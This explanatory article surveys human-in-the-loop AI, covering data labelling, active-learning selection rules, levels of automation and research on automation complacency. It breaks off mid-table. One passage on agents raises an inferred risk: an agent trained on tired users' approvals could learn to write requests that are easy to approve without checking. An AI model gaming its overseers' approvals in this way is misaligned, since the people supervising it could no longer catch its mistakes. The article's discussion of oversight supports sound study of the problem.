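# Human-in-the-loop AI: data labelling, interactive machine learning and human-robot collaboration

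## What a person in the loop does

Human-in-the-loop AI is any design in which people supply labels, corrections, comparisons, demonstrations, decisions or approvals while an AI system is in training or in use. The term covers work as different as drawing boxes round cars in street photographs, guiding a robot's arm through a factory task, and clicking "allow" before a coding assistant deletes a file. People are involved mainly because they know things that the data do not contain, or because somebody has to catch the machine's mistakes. Designs differ a good deal in whether people do catch those mistakes and whether taking part gives them any influence over the system.

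### How a model learns

A hospital might want software that sorts breast X-rays (mammograms) into those that are probably normal and those that need a closer look. The core of the software is a model, a program that turns an input (the X-ray) into an output (a score for how likely the image is to show a tumour). The model contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs fit a collection of examples, without anyone writing rules for what a tumour looks like. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also defines machine learning by contrasting learning from data with explicit programming.

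In the hospital's case, each example needs a label, the answer that goes with it, which is either "tumour" or "no tumour". The person who supplies the labels is called an annotator, and for mammograms this is likely to be a radiologist, whose time is expensive. In *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) observed that models had reached hundreds of millions of parameters while the supply of data grew far more slowly. They also cited an estimate that data scientists spend about 80% of their time processing data. Models that start from large amounts of unlabelled material ease the shortage, but according to Wu and colleagues, a precise model for a particular task often still needs labelled examples of that task.

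To check whether training has worked, the hospital tests the model on labelled scans that were not used in training. These scans are the test set, and the model's accuracy is the share of them it gets right. If test scans get into the training data, the score will be too high because the model has already been given the answers. People also label the test set, so if a radiologist missed a small tumour, a model that finds it is marked wrong.

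Some tasks have no single right answer to use as a label. If the software also drafts a report on each scan, for example, many drafts would be acceptable, and some would be better than others. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks. The model produces an output and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. When the reward comes from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

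### Where a person can enter

Radiologists can work on the hospital's system at several stages. Before training, they label the scans. During training, a radiologist may review the model's errors, notice that it keeps mistaking surgical clips for calcium deposits, and add corrected examples. Doctors can also read two draft reports on the same scan and pick the better one, which provides the reward for reinforcement learning. Once the system is in use, the model can pass a scan to a radiologist whenever the scan's score falls in an uncertain middle range, which is called deferral. If the software can take actions such as booking a biopsy or writing to the patient, the hospital can require a person's approval for each one.

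Labels, corrections and comparisons change the model, and so affect the treatment of every later patient. A ruling on one doubtful scan, or a refusal to book one biopsy, affects only that patient unless someone saves the decision as a new training example. A careless label can therefore cause harm much later, in cases the annotator never saw.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing*, whose title plays on "greenwashing", that the phrase "human in the loop" hides this difference, often to the seller's advantage. They advise anyone who encounters the phrase to ask whether the person acts during training or during use and, if during use, what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. For example, a hospital could truthfully advertise a human in the loop because radiologists labelled its training scans, even if nobody looks at its patients' own scans.

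### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known way of grading human involvement comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic wrote *Losing Humanity* (2012) to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divides robotic weapons into three categories. With a human in the loop, a weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without any human input.

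The categories are less distinct in practice, and Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision is so limited that it hardly matters. Supervision can also be limited in defensive weapons that Human Rights Watch classes as automatic rather than fully autonomous, such as an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. According to the robotic-warfare writer Peter W. Singer, the operator has about half a second to override the machine, and few operators are willing to challenge what they take to be its better judgement.

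Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture of a loop with a question about cause and effect: would there be any output if the person did nothing? If not, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the system would carry on, but the person could stop or change what it does, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. The levels of automation that engineers have long used to rank machines by their authority miss this distinction, because they treat asking for approval and allowing a few seconds for a veto as neighbouring steps on one scale.

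In the hospital, a radiologist who must sign each letter before it leaves is in the loop, even if she signs without reading. If the letters go out every evening unless she stops them, she is on the loop. In Baum and Laux's terms, she is still on the loop if she only reviews the records once a week, when she can change how the system treats future patients but cannot stop letters already sent. She can also exert control in advance by setting the score above which the software flags a scan. One person may hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm lane changes and may override the choice of route, while emergency braking happens too fast for a human to correct.

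They define where a person stands in the process, not how well the person does the job, and readily admit that effective oversight also takes ability, information and authority. The position still has legal consequences. Lawyers widely read the European Union's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", as calling for a person in the loop. Baum and Laux interpret the oversight required by the EU's AI Act as a corrective role on the loop. Wilson and colleagues add that rules covering only fully automated decisions give firms a reason to mention a human without saying what that human does.

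Baum and Laux apply their terms only to systems in operation. In the wider usage, a person is in the loop if the system needs human input to learn, decide or act, so annotators are included too.

### Three histories behind one phrase

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three origins, each of which gave the person a different job. This history partly explains the confusion about the role. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's interactions with the system provide data for further training.

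In the engineering tradition, the loop was an actual circuit. Sensors report to a controller, the controller sends instructions to motors, the motors change what the sensors pick up, and a human supervisor can join that circuit. Wilson and colleagues contrast this control loop with the everyday sense of keeping a colleague "in the loop", where the colleague receives information but normally isn't expected to act on it. The phrase can therefore describe both a pilot whose consent the aircraft needs and one who only receives information, though the second is in a weaker position. With weapons, the emphasis is on responsibility. Human Rights Watch objected to removing human command partly because it would then be unclear whom to hold accountable for an unlawful killing. The machine learning loop, a cycle of examples, errors and new examples, did not grow out of that concern, and Wilson and colleagues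 are right that nobody designed it as a form of oversight.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the three jobs now fall on one person, the user of an AI agent. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a hospital's booking software. A radiologist who approves an agent's request to book a biopsy is expected to spot a mistake, is authorising something that matters to a patient, and may also be producing training data with the same click. The jobs can interfere with one another. If she is tired and approves requests without checking them, developers who treat approvals as a sign of success may train the agent to write requests that are easy to approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues infer this risk from how such training works and do not claim to have measured it.

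### Who controls the learning

Human-in-the-loop machine learning methods are often sorted by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system selects the examples likely to improve it most, typically the scans with the least certain predictions, and the radiologist labels them. In interactive machine learning, the radiologist and the system share control. The radiologist corrects the model in short cycles, sees what each correction changed, and decides what to correct next. In machine teaching, the radiologist controls what the model learns and in what order. She might teach it to find the outline of the breast, then calcium deposits, then solid masses, much as a programmer breaks a large problem into parts.

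*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) describes all three approaches and criticises active learning for assuming that people like being efficient labelling machines. Machine teaching requires more from the expert and is meant for fields with deep knowledge but no large datasets. Wu and colleagues sort the same literature by the stage at which people come in: preparing data, intervening in training, or working within a larger system built around the model. Their scheme is useful to an engineer planning a project, but it leaves out who is in charge.

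Natarajan and colleagues' main objection is that in many systems labelled human-in-the-loop, the human decides and the AI helps, so the AI is the one in the loop. In their first example, a video service chooses what to show and people correct it when it recommends something unsuitable, so the AI decides. In their second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and software warns her that the patient has diabetes. She may keep the prescription because the pain is severe, or realise that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change it. Here the physician decides, and she would still treat patients without the software.

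The distinction matters most for testing. Accuracy on a test set is a fair measure of the video service, but it is not enough for the physician's software, because a correct warning doesn't help if she misreads or ignores it. That software should be judged by whether patients do better. Natarajan and colleagues concede that the two arrangements are often nested. In their examples, the search for signs of early Alzheimer's disease in brain scans is automated, while the physician draws up a treatment plan by choosing among the AI's suggestions.

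Natarajan and colleagues use these terms differently from Baum and Laux. They call the video service human-in-the-loop, but it runs well without anyone's correction, so by Baum and Laux's definition the human is on the loop. The physician is in the loop by that definition, because there is no prescription without one. Baum and Laux ask whether the process needs the person, while Natarajan and colleagues ask who makes the final decision. A radiologist can therefore be indispensable to a system as a source of labels without making the final decision on anything.

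### Reliability, and having a say

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct and safe results, including in unfamiliar conditions, and how well its failures are caught. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies to AI the practices engineers use to certify physical equipment. They write that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. For the mammogram software, this means saying whether a missed tumour and a false alarm count equally, and which scanners and patients the claim covers. When the hospital buys a new scanner, the old evidence may no longer apply.

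In this view, people are part of the system and can contribute to its failures. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. The repair is wrong, even though no single component appears to have failed. They also count a system as behaving reliably when it stops and hands a case to a person because its reasoning is incomplete, although doing so usually doesn't improve its accuracy score.

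Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, separate reliability from accuracy with numbers. They divide it into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limits on the harm a failure does. Their measure of consistent outcomes runs each of T tasks several times, takes the share p of successful runs for each task, and averages the result:

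C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

Suppose two versions of the scan software are both right 90% of the time. One is always right on 90 scans out of 100 and always wrong on the other ten, so every scan contributes 1 and C is 1. The other is right in nine runs out of ten on every scan, so every scan contributes (1.8 − 1)² and C is 0.64. If the ten scans the consistent version gets wrong all show dense breast tissue, the hospital can send scans of dense tissue to a radiologist and rely on the software for the rest. With the inconsistent version, the radiologist would have to check every scan.

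Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability over 24 months of new releases. Their sample predates the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the reason for measuring accuracy and reliability separately still holds.

Participatory management, a term from research on worker participation, means running an organisation so that the people who do the work share in decisions about it. *A Multifaceted Vision of the Human-AI Collaboration* (Puerta-Beldarrain, Gómez-Carmona and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this idea when it calls for end users to have more control over the decisions of intelligent systems and for designers to consider people's opinions and knowledge early. But people can have control over a system's outputs without sharing in decisions about how it is run.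 A radiologist who labels ten thousand mammograms shapes the model more than almost anyone else in the hospital, yet she may have had no part in deciding whether "uncertain" was an allowed label, how many missed tumours are acceptable, or whether the hospital should use the software at all.

Every design that puts a person in the loop raises the questions of which errors the person removes or adds and what the person may decide. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the other. An annotator can remove thousands of errors but decide nothing beyond the next label. A staff committee with full power over the software could set the threshold for flagging a scan too high and miss tumours that the old setting would have caught.

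## Supervising automatic machines, from the 1950s

Engineers and psychologists studied people in control loops long before anyone trained a model on labelled examples. They worked with pilots, air traffic controllers and the operators of chemical plants and power stations, whose automatic equipment followed rules that engineers had written. The operator's job was to do what the machine couldn't and to take over when it failed, but it didn't involve teaching the machine anything. Researchers still draw on this work when they ask whether people can supervise AI.

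### Dividing the work by a list

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which contained two short lists. One listed what people did better than the machines of the day, such as noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising and using judgement. The other listed what machines did better, such as responding quickly to control signals, applying great force smoothly, and storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. With these lists, it seemed, an engineer could design a system by breaking a job into tasks and giving each one to whichever did it better, a person or a machine.

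Fitts and his colleagues knew the method needed measurements of human performance that nobody had yet made. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a reviewer who concluded in 1985 that such data did not exist and probably never would. Better data would not have solved the whole problem, because the tasks in a job depend on one another. For example, an air traffic controller who no longer works out arrival times may lose track of where the aircraft are, and will need to know this when two come too close.

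### Levels of automation

By the 1970s, computers could run a machine for short periods without help. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied vehicles with mechanical arms that worked at depths dangerous to divers. Steering every movement of such an arm from the surface was slow and clumsy. Under supervisory control, the operator instead gives instructions to a computer, which moves the arm while the operator watches and steps in when necessary.

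An arm under development in their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked this way. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator guided the gripper to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, and entered commands to grip, turn half a circle and pull. If the pull met more than a set resistance, meaning the nut was still on the thread, the computer repeated the turn. Once the nut came free, the operator had control again. In an essay for the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan described the supervisor's work as planning the operation, programming the computer, monitoring it and dealing with faults.

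Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation because, as Sheridan recalled in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* (2017), people tended to think that a system was either automated or not. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated the levels in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the computer gives no help. It offers every option at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

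Suppose pressure is rising in a chemical tank and shutting the inlet valve would stop it. At level 3, the computer narrows the choice to shutting the inlet or opening a relief valve, and the operator chooses one and carries it out. At level 5, the computer recommends shutting the inlet and does so if she agrees. At level 6, it gives her 30 seconds to cancel before it shuts the inlet. At level 7, it shuts the inlet and then notifies her.

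The difference matters most if she is away from her desk, because the valve then stays open at levels 3 and 5 but shuts at levels 6 and 7. Shutting it saves the tank if the pressure really is rising, but shuts down a healthy plant if the reading came from a broken sensor. Between levels 5 and 6, she also goes from being in the loop to being on the loop.

A single level of automation describes most control rooms badly, so Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens set a separate level for each of four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In a chemical plant, gathering and analysis might both be highly automated, with sensors collecting every reading and software forecasting when the pressure will pass the safe limit. The operator might still choose the remedy unaided, then press a button to make a motor turn the valve.

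They wanted designers to judge each setting first by its effect on the operator's workload, awareness and skill, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be. They argued for this because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which Fitts's method had left out.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of that change is an earlier five-page paper, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). It begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and wants to remove them. But the designer also makes errors, which can be a major source of trouble in the plant, and leaves the operator with whatever tasks were too hard to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person who does them.

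One of those tasks is to take over when the automation fails. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process no better than a beginner. Yet a takeover may require more skill than ordinary running, because something is usually already wrong and the operator may have to take unusual actions under time pressure. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so the operator takes over a plant in worse condition than it seemed.

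The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act within seconds of an alarm doesn't have time to do this. Automation can also erode longer-term knowledge, since people learn how a process behaves largely by controlling it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never have the same practice. Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about people who supervise AI agents.

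Psychologists had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore has to rely on alarms, and somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge saw a more serious difficulty in asking operators to supervise a computer whose decisions they cannot check as they happen. Engineers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. That check may be worth little if human judgement was too poor for the task in the first place.

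She was also concerned with the job itself, which she called very boring but very responsible. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. The operators evidently had no accepted way to change how the automation divided their work, so they changed it when no managers were there. Pride and boredom may not have been their only reasons, since manual control would also have kept them in practice.

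### Testing the argument

Bainbridge based her argument on examples and other people's studies, and ran no experiment of her own. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested her argument about monitoring. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a simple computer flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The system's detection rate stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

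After about 20 minutes, people using systems with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching malfunctions the system had missed than people using one whose reliability changed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh called this complacency, a term already used in aviation safety, and presented the result as the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. People using a steady system seem to have formed a fixed expectation of it and stopped checking. When monitoring was the only task, however, people did it very well regardless of the system's reliability, so competition for attention explains the lapses better than laziness does. This result also counts somewhat against Bainbridge's claim that long monitoring is impossible, although failures in a real plant are far rarer than in a half-hour experiment.

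Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the related term automation bias in 1996, for the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A pilot may miss an engine fault because no warning light came on, or shut down a healthy engine because a warning light came on by mistake.

Operators who lose their up-to-date picture are said to lose situation awareness, which Endsley, an American engineer, defined in 1988 as perceiving what is around one, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. One of her examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode in which the same digits meant 3,300 feet per minute. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats taking over from a failing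 system as the least demanding form of oversight, and even that requires situation awareness.

In 1995 Endsley and a colleague tested how people perform when they take back control from an automated system. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, at levels of automation ranging from none to full. The program then failed and they had to continue alone. Those with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide, and awareness was generally poorer where the program had done more. The experiment was too short for skills to decay, so it isolates one of the mechanisms Bainbridge described. The researchers attributed the loss of awareness mainly to participants passively receiving answers instead of actively working on the problem.

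*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that took over progressively more of a supervisory task. The more an aid did, the better people performed with it and the worse they performed after losing it. Two of the three researchers also contributed to a 2014 analysis that pooled 18 experiments. It related the amount of automation to performance using a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 (opposite rankings) through 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 in the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown.

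The damage seemed greatest when automation chose the action as well as analysing information. In experiments that made this change, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. But that figure comes from only two experiments, both from the same Berlin laboratory, so it is a weak basis for a design rule.

### Keeping the operator involved

Many researchers replied to Bainbridge by proposing intermediate levels of automation, which would keep the person busy enough to stay aware. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) offers some support. Twelve professional pilots in a simulator tracked a course and monitored instruments themselves, while a computer helped with targeting. They responded faster on the monitoring task when the computer found the target and left them to release the weapon than when it did all of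 the targeting.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, found more mixed results among 30 participants. Automating the execution of a task helped performance most in normal operation but made recovery from failures worse. Automating the choice of action lowered workload and improved situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. When person and computer drew up the options together, an intermediate level of automation, performance was worse than when either did so alone. The analysis of 18 experiments did not find a safe intermediate level either, since each increase in automation tended to bring some further loss after a breakdown.

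It is uncertain how far these findings apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured a return to manual control, and its correlation was zero. In their own experiment, licensed nuclear operators worked with four levels of automated procedures in a full-scale simulator. More automation left routine performance unchanged and improved situation awareness. Their criticism is a persuasive argument against using the levels to predict performance in a complex plant, but a handful of experiments cannot establish that experts are immune. Johnson (2025) still describes the trade-off between routine performance and recovery as clear. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports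 mixed results from research on drivers who supervise partly automated cars. Some of the studies it pooled found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

Bainbridge herself put more weight on training. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where that was impossible, practice on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need general strategies for solving problems. The plants that fail least may need the most training, because their operators get the least practice from ordinary work. The pooled experiments do not show how well such training works, since none trained people by exposing them to the automation's failures.

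The evidence on better displays is also incomplete. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to make decisions in a way, and at a speed, that an operator could follow, even if that made them less efficient. She also suspected that a display could be too good, because operators who never have to work anything out may learn little about the plant. The 2014 analysis found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off, but it included too few experiments to rule out a benefit.

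Some employers have instead given operators more choice over the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an American aviation working group which found that several airlines had begun with rigid levels of automation for their pilots. The airlines learned from experience that autopilot, automatic throttle and flight computer cannot be ranked on a single scale, and they revised their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. It is unclear from the working group's account whether pilots helped write the new policies. Bainbridge had imagined a similar freedom for plant operators, who might enrich their work by designing their own displays.

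## Choosing which examples people should label, from the 1990s

A model that learns from examples can improve with every label. Examples are usually plentiful, and the difficulty is paying people to label them. A hospital may have 100,000 old mammograms but only enough of a radiologist's time to label 1,000.

Labelling a random sample works badly when the model has to learn a rare category, though it is the simplest plan. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, considered a category that covers one text in 1,000. A random sample of 500 texts will probably include none from that category, so the model would have no examples of what it is supposed to recognise. Active learning aims to make better use of the same number of labels by having the model choose which examples people label.

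### The labelling cycle

The hospital would first train a rough model on a few labelled scans. It would then run the model over the whole archive and rank the unlabelled scans by a selection rule, such as how uncertain the model is about each one. The radiologist would label the top few scans but wouldn't choose them. The hospital would then retrain the model on all the labels so far and rank the remaining scans again, repeating the cycle until the money ran out or the model was good enough.

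Some earlier methods had the program make up examples for a teacher to label. A made-up text is likely to be gibberish, so Lewis and Gale, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, selected from real ones. They used 319,463 Associated Press headlines and ten rare subjects, such as bonds and hostages. For each subject, they started with three headlines that belonged to it and added four per round for 249 rounds, making 999 labels. Random selection needed at least 100,000 headlines to do as well in most cases, and 500 times as many labels in some.

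That figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit. For six of the ten subjects, the model trained on 999 selected headlines did better than one trained on the entire collection, which suggests that the training procedure made poor use of large samples. Lewis and Gale suspected that the problem lay in the step that chose which words to consider. The program also looked up each label in the agency's own keywords instead of asking a person. Most later experiments simulate the annotator in this way too, which leaves out fatigue and waiting time.

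### Rules for selecting examples

Lewis and Gale selected the headlines whose estimated probability of belonging to the subject was closest to 0.5. This is uncertainty sampling, and its most common form today measures uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives probability pⱼ to each possible answer j, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

A scan with a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of −(0.5 × −1) − (0.5 × −1) = 1 bit, the maximum for two answers. A scan with a 90/10 prediction has an entropy of about 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits, so the radiologist would get the 50/50 scan first. With only two answers, ranking by entropy gives the same order as ranking by closeness to 0.5.

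With three or more possible answers, different measures of uncertainty can select different examples to label. Suppose a model classifies scans as "normal", "benign lump" or "tumour". It gives these answers probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1% for one scan, and 40%, 30% and 30% for another. Entropy is higher for the second scan (1.57 bits against 1.07) because all three answers are plausible, so sampling by entropy would select that one. Margin sampling uses only the gap between the two most likely answers, so it would select the first scan, where the gap is 1 percentage point rather than 10.

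A model may give a 50/50 prediction for two reasons. It may have seen too few scans of that kind, in which case another label would help. Or the scan may be so blurred that radiologists would split evenly over it, in which case one more opinion adds little. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and the second aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the data.

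A committee of models can help to separate them. In query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, the learner draws two models at random from all those that fit the labels so far and requests a label only where the two disagree. Drawing at random from every model that fits is rarely possible, so Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used a common substitute. They trained ten models on different random resamples of the labelled data. For text classification, they measured disagreement as

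D = (1/K) × Σₖ Σⱼ pₖⱼ log₂ (pₖⱼ / p̄ⱼ)

where K is the number of models, pₖⱼ is the probability that model k gives to answer j, and p̄ⱼ is the committee's average for that answer. If one of two members predicts 90/10 and the other 10/90, D is 0.53 bits. If both predict 50/50, D is zero. The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so entropy would rank them equally, while the committee rule requests a label only for the first.

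Neither rule prevents the radiologist from getting twenty nearly identical scans in one batch, all uncertain for the same reason. Lewis and Gale took half of each batch from just above 0.5 and half from just below, partly to limit exact duplicates. Diversity rules address the problem directly. A widely used one, core-set selection, picks the unlabelled example x that is farthest from its nearest labelled neighbour z:

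x* = argmax over x of [min over z of d(x, z)]

Here d is the distance between two examples, usually computed from the model's internal description of them. Used alone, this rule can select examples the model already labels correctly, so many systems combine diversity with uncertainty. *Introducing GIST* (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026) describes a Google algorithm that selects for both diversity and usefulness, with a mathematical guarantee on the quality of the result.

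### Ten labels instead of a thousand

The possible gain is easiest to see with 1,000 points in order along a line. Points to the left of some threshold are labelled "no" and points to the right "yes", and the learner has to find the threshold. It can lie in 1,001 places, counting both ends. Either label for the middle point rules out about half of them, and the learner next asks about the middle of the remaining range, a procedure called binary search. The number of places left is at most 501 after one label, then 251, 126, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so ten labels always suffice.

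Random selection finds the exact threshold only if the labelled points include the two on either side of it, and a person would need to label about 950 points to have a 90% chance of that. An approximate answer takes fewer labels, but random selection still needs more than a learner that chooses its own points. Zhu (2023) explains in *Interactive Machine Learning*, a dissertation revised in December 2025, that an error of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε labels with random selection and log(1/ε) when the learner chooses.

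Binary search depends on every answer being right. If the first label is wrong, the learner permanently discards the half of the line that contains the threshold. It can guard against this by collecting several opinions on each example, but these are least informative near the threshold, where the learner most needs them. If annotators give the more common answer with probability 0.5 + γ, it takes roughly 1/γ² opinions to identify that answer. At 90% agreement this means about six opinions, and at 55% about 400. A learner that always pursues the least certain example can therefore use most of its labels on examples where annotators are almost evenly split. Theorists have proved that with enough noise of this kind, active learning has no advantage over random selection.

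Complex models also reduce the gain. Suppose the "yes" points form a single run of ten on the line. A "no" at the middle point no longer rules out either side, and the learner may have to try every tenth point, about 100 labels, before it finds a "yes" and can search for the two ends. Lewis and Gale avoided much of this search by starting with three positive examples, but if these were unrepresentative, the program took a long time to find more. A neural network can represent far more complicated patterns than a single run, so each answer may reveal little about the rest of the data. According to Zhu, exponential savings like those of binary search typically appear only with fairly simple models, and only if the chance of a wrong label stays well below 50%.

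Zhu's own remedy is to let the model abstain, with a penalty slightly lower than that of a random guess. If a random guess is wrong half the time, its average penalty is 0.5, and the penalty for abstaining might be 0.45. Where annotators agree only 52% of the time, even the best possible answer is wrong 48% of the time, so abstaining is better and requesting more labels there is unnecessary. Zhu proved that this restores the exponential savings without assuming that noise is low, and extended the result to neural networks. In a hospital, a radiologist would handle the cases on which the model abstains, so some of the labour saved in training would be needed once the system is in use.

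### Selection in practice

Lowell and colleagues tested whether the savings hold up on ordinary tasks. They simulated active learning on four collections of text, including film and customer reviews, with three kinds of model and three selection rules. In 75% of the combinations of model, collection and sample size, at least one rule beat random selection. But users have to choose a rule before they know which will work best, and a given rule beat random selection in only 60.9% of cases.

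The results were worse when one model selected the data and another learned from it, with the selected data beating a random sample in only 37.5% of cases. On the customer reviews, for example, one type of neural network reached 74.1% accuracy with random examples and 74.8% with examples it had selected itself, but only 71.5% with examples another type of network had selected. Examples that are hard for one model may be easy for its successor, and a collection of them no longer resembles the data the successor will process in use. This is a serious drawback because labels are expensive and people keep them for years, while models quickly become outdated. A hospital that chose its 1,000 scans to suit the model of 2018 would have had to keep using them to train several later generations of software.

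Active learning did better at finding the names of people, places and organisations in text, where it consistently beat random selection, even when the labelled data was used to train a different model. Lowell and colleagues could not say in advance which tasks would benefit, and noted that checking requires a large set of randomly selected labels, an expense that active learning is supposed to avoid. They also found that swapping one standard set of word representations for another changed the results considerably.

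A model that selects its own training data may also pick outliers or redundant examples, as Andersen and Maalej (2023) warn in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*. A mammogram blurred by the patient's movement might get a very uncertain prediction and be very different from every other scan, so both uncertainty and diversity rules would put it near the top of the list for labelling. The radiologist would then spend time on an image from which the model would learn almost nothing about normal scans.

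Results in later tests are mixed, and the gains are much smaller than 500-fold. In one comparison in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), random selection reached 61.9% accuracy with the full labelling budget, while six established selection rules reached between 62.8% and 64.6%. The best of them, BADGE, which combines uncertainty with diversity, reached 60.5% with half the budget. Random selection needed three-quarters of the budget to reach about the same accuracy, so BADGE used about a third fewer labels, a useful saving when a radiologist is doing the labelling. On tabular data, however, Hofman and colleagues found that none of the newer uncertainty methods they tested beat plain margin sampling, and most did not beat random selection.

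*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reviews the use of active learning for tasks such as identifying species. It lists conditions in which active learning may do no better than random selection: very few labels at the start, large batches, and data that differ from the training material. It considers a comparison with random selection essential and recommends repeating it several times. The reported accuracy of random selection has varied by as much as 13% between studies with the same data and settings, so comparing against a single unlucky random sample can make a useless selection rule look good.

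A project also needs labels for randomly chosen examples to test its model, and active learning cannot replace these. Lewis and Gale noted that it is hard to estimate a model's accuracy from examples that were selected because they were difficult. The hospital would therefore need to spend part of its budget on a random test set, and a small project may then have little left for active learning.

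### Combining selection with language models

A language model can now label an entire archive cheaply, leaving experts to settle only the doubtful labels. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a system of this kind for finding advertisements that break Google's rules. A language model first labels each advertisement as, say, clickbait or harmless. The system groups similar advertisements within each label and looks for overlaps between the two sets of groups. It then finds pairs of near neighbours with opposite labels and sends them to human experts, giving priority to pairs that cover more of the material. Choosing such pairs is a form of uncertainty sampling, since they lie on the model's boundary between the labels, and spreading the choice across groups adds diversity.

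Some of the experts' labels train the model and the rest test it, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving. Krause and Chang compared this method with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers, for two tasks and two model sizes. They measured each model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

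| Model and task | Trained on about 100,000 crowd labels | Trained on a few hundred selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
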